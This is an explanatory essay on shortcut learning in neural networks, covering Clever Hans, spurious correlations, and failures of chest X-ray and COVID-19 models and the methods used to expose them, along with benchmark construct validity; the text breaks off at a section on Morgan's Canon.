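# Diagnosing shortcut learning in deep learning: why shortcuts go unnoticed, how they can be found, and why there is no common method

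## What is a shortcut, and what would count as diagnosing one?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gives right answers by using a rule its makers did not intend, and goes wrong once conditions change. It is common in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Diagnosing a shortcut means finding out what that rule depends on. Psychologists studying animals faced the same problem long before computer scientists did.

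Their best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, read numbers and named dates. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with number cards that sometimes only the horse could see, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could still see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it.

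The card experiment showed that Hans could not read numbers, but not what he was doing instead. Pfungst found out by giving the cue on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. An earlier test with smaller blinders had been misleading. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked over the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual sign.

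A second animal story comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gathered many scattered failures of neural networks under one name. Rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The evidence is much weaker than for Hans, because the source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the person who told it confirmed by email in 2019. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the article, places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford.

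### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but does not transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. A decision rule here is any mapping from inputs to outputs, so every trained network implements one.

Their example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that keep this arrangement. When the experimenters move the shapes to other positions, its accuracy falls to chance, because it has learned location instead of shape. Both rules give the right label for every training picture, so nothing in those pictures favours shape, even though a person would find it the obvious answer. This network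 connects every pixel to every unit of the next layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Researchers usually split one collection of labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. The model learns a rule from the training set, and researchers use the test set, which the model has not seen, to check whether the rule works on similar data. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same process of generating and sampling examples, and the test is called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, as the pictures with moved shapes do.

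Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four nested sets, each inside the one before:

- All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels too.
- Training solutions, which label the training set correctly. Some of these overfit: they get the training pictures right and fail on new pictures of the same kind.
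- I.i.d. test solutions, which also pass the test set. For stars and moons there are at least three of them: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
- The intended solution, which keeps working on o.o.d. tests as well. Here that is judging by shape.

Shortcuts are rules that pass the i.i.d. test but are not the intended solution. An o.o.d. test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on. Randomising the size of the shapes, for example, would cause a network that counts white pixels to fail but would not affect one that uses location. Passing one such test therefore rules out one family of shortcuts but is little evidence against the others.

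### Relevant features and spurious correlations

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives a more formal definition. It starts with the set of all features of the data, from raw pixels to attributes such as the colour of a wing. A task maps input features to a target feature, the label. An input feature is relevant if it belongs to the intended way of solving the task. A correlation between an irrelevant input feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

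Their running example is a set of photographs to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. The makers want the model to classify by the bird itself, but waterbirds mostly appear against water, so the background also predicts the label. If the makers had wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. The definition therefore depends on what somebody intended, and researchers do not all use the same criteria. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness as four grounds for calling a correlation spurious.

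Steinmann and colleagues separate two origins of spurious correlations. They treat any dataset as a distorted view of a true distribution, which covers everything in the world. A *world-induced* correlation already exists in the true distribution. For example, waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. A *sampling-induced* correlation arises from the distortion. If every waterbird photograph in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the label in that dataset but not outside it. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidents of collection, though an attacker can also plant one. The distinction matters for diagnosis because better sampling can remove the signature correlation, while a perfectly representative set of photographs would still show most waterbirds on water.

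In this literature, "confounder" often loosely means a shortcut cue. In its causal sense, it means a common cause of two things. In the bird example, if a bird's body and abilities determine both where it lives and which label it gets, they are the confounder, and the background is merely correlated with the label through them.

### Why training favours easy features

Spurious cues usually appear in the data alongside relevant ones, so a model could in principle learn to predict labels without them. But training rewards correct labels without specifying how to arrive at them. The rule a model learns therefore depends on the network's architecture, the data, the loss function (the formula that scores errors) and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network). In practice, these tend to favour whatever is easy to learn. In the experiments of *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021),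 several cues predicted the label equally well, but networks still relied on some over others in a regular order, for example colour over orientation.

Ease can even outweigh accuracy. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets with two features and varied separately how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently easy to extract, networks preferred it. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In a version with images, a standard vision network favoured the object that covered more pixels even when that object was the poorer guide to the label. (They call ease of extraction "availability". In the next part of this section an available cue is simply one that predicts the label in the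 data.)

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a quantitative account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule *p* is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples L dominates, and a simple shortcut wins. As N grows, accuracy counts for more, and a complex but more accurate rule takes over at

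N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If, say, the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch comes at 2,000 examples. In tests on handwritten digits with added colour and watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

The watermarks were hard to learn but highly predictive. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more. More data can therefore remove a simple shortcut and later introduce a complicated one. These results come from constructed images with separable cues. In real tasks, where many features are each partly predictive, Marty and colleagues expect networks to blend features more than switch between them.

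Ease of learning only partly explains which spurious features a model takes up. Steinmann and colleagues cite cases in which models took up a spurious cue that was not inherently easier, and others in which the relevant features were noisier. The premise of *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), that spurious features hurt generalisation only when they are easier to learn than the core features, therefore looks too strong. Still, a dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given model never takes up.

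### Four claims a diagnosis can make

People who report a shortcut may be making any of four claims, and they often present evidence for one as if it established another.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The cue predicts the label in the data | Statistics of the dataset; no model is involved |
| Encoded | The model's internal representation carries information about the cue | A second model that can read the cue from the first one's internal activity |
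| Relied on | The model's output depends on the cue | A change in the output when the cue alone changes |
| Harmful | The reliance causes errors or unfair treatment in use | Results under conditions of use, and evidence that ties the bad ones to the cue |

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated search for shortcuts in text classifiers, illustrates the difference between a cue being available in the data and a model relying on it. In MNLI, one of the datasets it examines, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this describes the sentences people wrote for the dataset, not what a model uses. To test whether a model relies on such a cue, the system rewrites examples to remove it while keeping their meaning,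 then measures how far the model's probability for the associated label drops. Of ten cues, this test confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. It confirmed none on a sentiment task. Reliance is therefore a property of a particular trained model, and analysing the dataset alone cannot establish it. One weakness of the test is that, when an example contains several cues, the system by default removes several at once, so some of the effect measured for one cue may be due to another.

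Misreadings are most common for encoding. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the cue from the model's internal activity. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the cue. Suppose a network's last internal layer holds two numbers, *x* and *y*. Objects are blue when *x + y* is positive and round when *x − y* is positive. A network that sorts by colour needs both numbers, so a probe can read shape from them perfectly. Yet if shape changes while *x + y* stays the same, the network's answer about colour does not change. The output layer determines how the network uses the information, and the probe replaces that layer with its own.

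*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may also succeed by picking up something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A failed probe proves little, since another kind of probe might have succeeded. The remedy is to intervene on the model. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the information that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this method with making explicit the distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information that affects its behaviour. A probe's score did not reliably predict how much the deletion changed the model's behaviour.

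Current tools still don't clearly separate encoding an attribute from using it. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a package of more than twenty detection methods for medical imaging. It defines shortcut detection as finding information about a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, in a model's representation beyond what the diagnosis explains. In the table's terms, a positive result under that definition supports a claim of encoding, but it doesn't show whether any classifier built on the representation uses the attribute.

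Relying on a feature is not always harmful. Breast cancer is more common in women, so it may be appropriate for a diagnostic model to take sex into account. People also use context to recognise things. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) therefore calls a feature harmful only if it can trigger a class by itself, when the object is absent. For example, one image classifier labelled bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. Such a fault may not lower the classifier's score on a standard test.

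Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured encoding and harm in the same models. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, some on data in which patients with and without the condition were similar in age, and some on data in which patients with the condition were about eleven years older. They then compared models from the two groups that encoded age equally well, with a probe able to predict a patient's age to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on age-balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on the unbalanced data.

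Brown and colleagues' other cases show that harm can occur without a demonstrated shortcut. A skin-condition model encoded age strongly, and its performance in recognising acne, which mostly affects the young, varied widely across ages. They varied how strongly the model encoded age and found no significant matching change in unfairness (a correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07), so they concluded that something other than a shortcut was probably responsible. But the chest X-ray models trained on unaltered data gave a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.02), which they counted as a shortcut. Because the two correlations are close, the acne result is better read as a failure to detect reliance on age than as proof that there was none.

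## Why do shortcuts go unnoticed?

A model that has learned a shortcut passes an i.i.d. test, but its developers might still notice it by testing the model on data from elsewhere, inspecting the inputs, comparing several models, or having reviewers read the results. The best-documented failures of these checks come from medical imaging, where differences in hospitals' equipment and patients leave traces in the scans.

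### The test set contains the same cue

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether networks that read chest X-rays work outside the hospitals whose scans they were trained on. To their knowledge, nobody had checked this before. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and its labelling software counted a report as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

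The researchers trained a convolutional network on combined scans from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on other patients from the same two hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, as the flagging threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

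The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test scans, compared with 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. An invented example shows how the pooled score can be higher than both of the separate scores.

Suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each. At A, 340 patients have pneumonia (34%), and at B, 10 do (1%). A model ignores the lungs, recognises which hospital took the scan, and gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. There are 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who does not:

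| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Pairs | Model's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 336,600 | Right | 336,600 |
| From A | From A | 224,400 | Tie | 112,200 |
| From B | From B | 9,900 | Tie | 4,950 |
| From B | From A | 6,600 | Wrong | 0 |

The AUC across both hospitals is 453,750 / 577,500, or about 0.79. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model is useless to a doctor there. A random split does not reveal this. If the developers hold back a random fifth of the patients, they can expect about 68 pneumonia cases among 200 patients from A and 2 among 200 from B, so the model scores about 0.79 again.

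Zech and colleagues made the same calculation with their real data. Ranking the pooled test scans only by each hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. This is higher than in the invented example because NIH, the hospital with the low rate, supplied most of the test scans and therefore most of the patients without pneumonia.

A separate network could also tell which hospital a scan came from, correctly identifying 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

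This shows only that the cue was available and that a network could detect it. To test whether pneumonia networks used it, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every cohort had a 5% pneumonia rate, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana scans.

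| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the standard test and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the decline there is uncertain. But the gap between the two scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts and absent in the balanced one.

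The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

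Held-out test data are useful for detecting overfitting, and Zech and colleagues took the usual precautions against it, including stopping training when performance on a separate tuning set no longer improved. But the training, tuning and test scans all came from the same mix of hospitals, so none of these precautions discouraged the network from using the hospital as a cue.

### Outside data can share the cue

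Testing a model on data from another source can reveal a lot about its shortcuts but can also miss some, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed.

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Few X-rays of infected patients existed, so the teams took positive and negative cases from different collections. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive scans, which others had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative scans from the NIH. They describe this as near "worst-case confounding", because any systematic difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

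Their network did very well on held-back scans from this dataset, but lost half of its predictive performance on a second dataset, from the region of Valencia in Spain. They expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because its positive and negative scans came from the same region, but the performance of networks trained on it also dropped sharply on outside scans.

A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The label "positive" might also have had different meanings in the two datasets, because journal figures tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests that can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

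They then edited the scans. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative scan. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, no more than about four had a larger effect on either scan.

Left-right markers differ between hospitals, so a network that relies on them scores worse on scans from an outside hospital. Other cues recur across hospitals, and an outside test can miss a network's reliance on them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in scans from new hospitals too. For example, if infected patients are more often men at both the original and the outside hospital, a network can use sex to improve its predictions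 at both, and its score on the outside test will overstate how well it detects disease.

For sex and beam direction, the evidence shows only that a COVID-19 network *could* use the cue in both datasets. The evidence is stronger for the patient's position, because moving the shoulders to the top of a negative scan raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold, and positive and negative scans differ in position in the same way in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, since half of the performance was lost on outside data and shared cues probably explain some of the rest, but they did not measure how much those cues contributed.

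A shared cue can come from standard medical practice rather than from how a dataset was assembled. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the condition. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a network could perform well in tests at many hospitals. But it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

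The chest tube example is a good reason to think that a correlation can be spurious even if it holds across settings, though some researchers argue otherwise. The tube's correlation with the disease is stable, but it exists because someone has already made the diagnosis.

These studies are now several years old. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, DeGrave thought it "safe to assume" that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The problem has continued since the pandemic. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on a tool for editing chest X-rays, lists differences between institutions, patients' age, sex and size, and medical devices as well-established sources of shortcuts. Cajas and colleagues cite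 a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. They also point to a newer risk. Developers now build many medical tools on the same large pre-trained models, so a shortcut cue that one such model encodes can spread to every tool built on it.

### Averages hide the groups that fail

Even when a shortcut fails on outside data, the overall score may not show it. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. When they plot the two accuracies with a point for each model, the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on new data.

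Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that the rising line can hide large groups of examples for which the opposite is true. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data, between 710 and 4,200 depending on the dataset, and measure each one's accuracy on held-back data of the same kind.
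2. Run every model on the new data and record which examples it gets right.
3. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy correlates most negatively with accuracy on the familiar data.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

In one test, models learned to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays using four collections and were then evaluated on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total.

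A model can do better than another overall and still do worse on three quarters of the data. Suppose its accuracy is 2 points lower on three quarters of the patients and 20 points higher on the rest. Its average accuracy is then 3.5 points higher, so anyone who chooses by the average picks the model that is worse for most patients.

The affected subset made up 6% of the images in a set of sketches of everyday objects, 25% in a set of wildlife photographs, and about half of the online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the project, said that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT News).

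The published correlations support only the weaker claim that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on certain subsets. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3, or even −0.6, does not imply that the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data had the lowest accuracy on the subset.

Several checks also suggest that the negative correlations are not just an artefact of searching through tens of thousands of examples. The correlations stayed negative in models that were not used in the search. In the chest X-ray data, they were weaker but still negative even when those models had a different type of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the method was not simply collecting hard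 or mislabelled cases. In the sketch data, the search found only a small subset with a negative correlation.

OODSelect does not identify the cue that the models relied on. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones showed bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, much like the training data. This difference suggests what the models had relied on. For the chest X-rays, records of the patients' conditions helped show that models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Most datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the answers were inconsistent.

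Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the selected subsets on vision-language models, which had learned from images and text but had not been trained specifically for these tasks. For these models, the correlations were strongly positive, reaching 0.94 for the chest X-rays. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the "familiar" and "new" images may have been equally new to the models or, since many of the datasets are public, equally familiar.

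When developers already know which groups to worry about, they can report accuracy for each group separately, but this works poorly if a group is tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting shortcuts, and chose among versions of each model by their accuracy across groups in a validation set, which is data held back for such choices. The validation scores substantially overestimated the final test scores. In some cases a minority group had only two validation examples. A model that guesses between two labels gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search through many versions will easily find one that looks fair by luck. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the version chosen by validation score did worse on the test data than another available version.

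### Some cues are invisible to people

Looking at the data by hand, as Zech and colleagues did, helps only with cues that people can see. A 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* demonstrated this with implausible labels. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital system, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the accuracy as surprising.

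Knee X-rays do not show what people eat and drink. The team traced the predictions to other information in the images, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic that took the scan. Eating habits vary from place to place, so a network that recognises the clinic can use it to help predict the patient's diet. The network may also use sex and age, since both are related to drinking habits and networks can often estimate them from scans. The network could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

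The researchers tried to remove these cues, with only marginal success. Brandon Hill, a co-author, said that when they prevented the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The same problem arises with chest X-rays, where most regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify the hospital, so blacking out the metal token would have left the network many other cues.

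The absurd labels made the shortcut obvious. If the same networks had been equally accurate at predicting which patients would later need surgery, the result could have passed for a medical discovery. Hill concludes that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to look for new patterns in medicine. He adds that people easily assume a model sees an image as they do, which makes them less likely to look for another explanation.

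Some cues may have no description that a person could check. Salaudeen and colleagues mention that networks can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays using features nobody has yet been able to see. A cue can also lie inside the part of the image where a doctor would look. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered up different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease diagnosed from photographs of the back of the eye. An attribution map may not show whether a network uses a shortcut either, according to the study, because the network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature in it.

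### Equal scores can come from different rules

In the two-hospital example, the model that recognises the hospital has an AUC of 0.79. A second model could ignore the hospital and detect pneumonia from the lungs moderately well, with an AUC of 0.79 at A, at B and on the two combined. The standard test gives both models the same score. At a third hospital, the first model would score 0.5, while the second would still score 0.79 if signs of pneumonia look the same there.

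*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline (the data, network, training procedure and test used to select a model) underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently once deployed.

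The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues already showed that several rules can pass the same test. Underspecification adds that a single pipeline may produce different rules on different runs. Runs can differ because a random number, the seed, determines such things as the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. One of the paper's experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their seed. Developers normally regard the seed as a technical detail, and few would think to retest a model because the seed had changed.

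This problem differs from the one in the pneumonia study, where relying on the hospital raised the test score, so the standard test favoured the shortcut. In an underspecified pipeline, the shortcut and the intended solution score about equally well on the test, and which one the developers get depends partly on luck. Google Research's summary of the paper, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, similarly separates underspecification from two familiar causes of failure, badly chosen data and a mismatch between the training task and the real one. Behaviour can still vary between training runs after developers have dealt with both.

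Chance only partly determines which shortcuts a network learns. The cue-preference experiments in the previous section showed that networks have a fairly regular order of preference among equally predictive cues, and the subsets that OODSelect found held for models with different architectures and starting points. Some shortcuts will therefore appear in nearly every training run, and others only in some. A diagnosis that finds no shortcuts applies only to the network tested, so a retrained network needs a new diagnosis even if the data are the same.

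### Looking for shortcuts is costly and can lower the score

Shortcuts also go unnoticed because most researchers in medical imaging do not routinely look for them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review that considered 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analyzed 37 in detail, concludes that most current machine learning studies in the field neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. For example, DeGrave and colleagues cite six earlier papers on COVID-19 models that used data allowing near worst-case confounding.

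Incentives probably contribute to this, though the direct evidence is thin. The review documents what studies leave out but doesn't establish why. Authors may omit a test because they expect no reward for it, but they may also lack outside data or records about the patients, or may not have thought of it. None of the studies described here compared how reviewers or conferences treat papers that do and do not report a shortcut.

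The effort needed to look for shortcuts is easier to document. DeGrave and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier in about five hours. To find out what such a classifier could be using, one of their methods required training additional networks that turn negative scans into positive-looking ones, and each of these took about a week on the same type of processor. OODSelect requires hundreds or thousands of trained models per dataset, although Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so others don't have to repeat the work. Checking a few examples takes little effort but is unreliable. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only with many.

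A team that removes a shortcut often gets a lower score on the standard test. In the pneumonia example, the network trained on balanced data scored lowest at the original two hospitals and highest at Indiana. A leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their score on a fixed test, would have ranked the five networks in the opposite order from Indiana if it had used only the scores from the original hospitals. This happens even if nobody intends it, whenever the ranking uses one average and the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

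Reviewers can also help reveal shortcuts. Zech and colleagues calculated how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia (AUC 0.861) only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

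## What does a high score show about a model's abilities?

Developers rarely care about a dataset for its own sake. They test a model on photographs to find out whether it can recognise objects, or on exam questions to find out whether it can reason. The step from the score to the ability is an argument, and people usually leave one of its premises unstated:

1. The model scores well on the dataset.
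2. A model can score well on this dataset only by using the ability.
3. Therefore the model has the ability.

In the pneumonia study, identifying the hospital was enough for a high score, so the unstated premise was false. The conclusion could still be true, because a network with the same score might detect pneumonia from the lungs, but the score is poor evidence that it does.

A high score is weaker evidence that a model has an ability when models without the ability can easily reach the same score. Suppose that 90% of models with the ability would pass a test and 10% of models without it would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by nine, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 90%. If a shortcut lets 60% of the models without the ability pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the same starting probability to 60%.

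In their article on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a dataset is much easier to solve than the name of the ability it is meant to test suggests. Some language models did well on datasets for "natural language inference", which sounds demanding, by detecting key words. They compare these models to a student who memorizes a history chapter and does well in a multiple-choice exam. An essay question would distinguish that student from one who understands the history.

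### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem when testing intelligence and personality, which they can't measure directly as they can height. They call such a quantity a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from a 1955 article by Cronbach and Meehl to large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree, so models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on others. Discriminant validity means that these scores follow each other more closely than they follow scores on tests of something else. The simplest mathematical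 version is a latent factor model. In its basic form, with scores measured from their average,

x_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij,

where x_ij is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, θ_i the model's unobserved ability, λ_j the strength with which that benchmark depends on the ability, and ε_ij everything else.

The formula does not determine what θ measures. If several language-inference datasets all used "never" more often in contradictions, models that relied on the word would do well on all of them. The scores would agree, and θ would partly measure sensitivity to "never". Agreement between benchmarks is therefore good evidence against a shortcut only if the benchmarks are unlikely to share a cue.

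Few benchmark papers carry out these checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, though almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where two reviewers read the same paper (46 papers), they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

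A benchmark can unintentionally misrepresent a model's abilities. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues' longest example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems whose makers also recommend it for probing "informal reasoning". The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original ones had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

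Tests for shortcuts need construct validity too. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo examined datasets that researchers use to test whether models work in new settings. On many of them, a model can use every correlation in its training data, including spurious ones, and still do well on the new data, so a good score is not evidence that the model avoids spurious correlations. Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend choosing benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line, the close match between scores on familiar and new data described in the previous section.

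### Morgan's Canon

People also read too much into a score because they assume that a machine solves a problem as they would, even though they accept that artificial units differ from biological neurons. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "same-strategy assumption" for the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like algorithm. For example, if a network names objects correctly, it seems natural to suppose that it uses their shapes.

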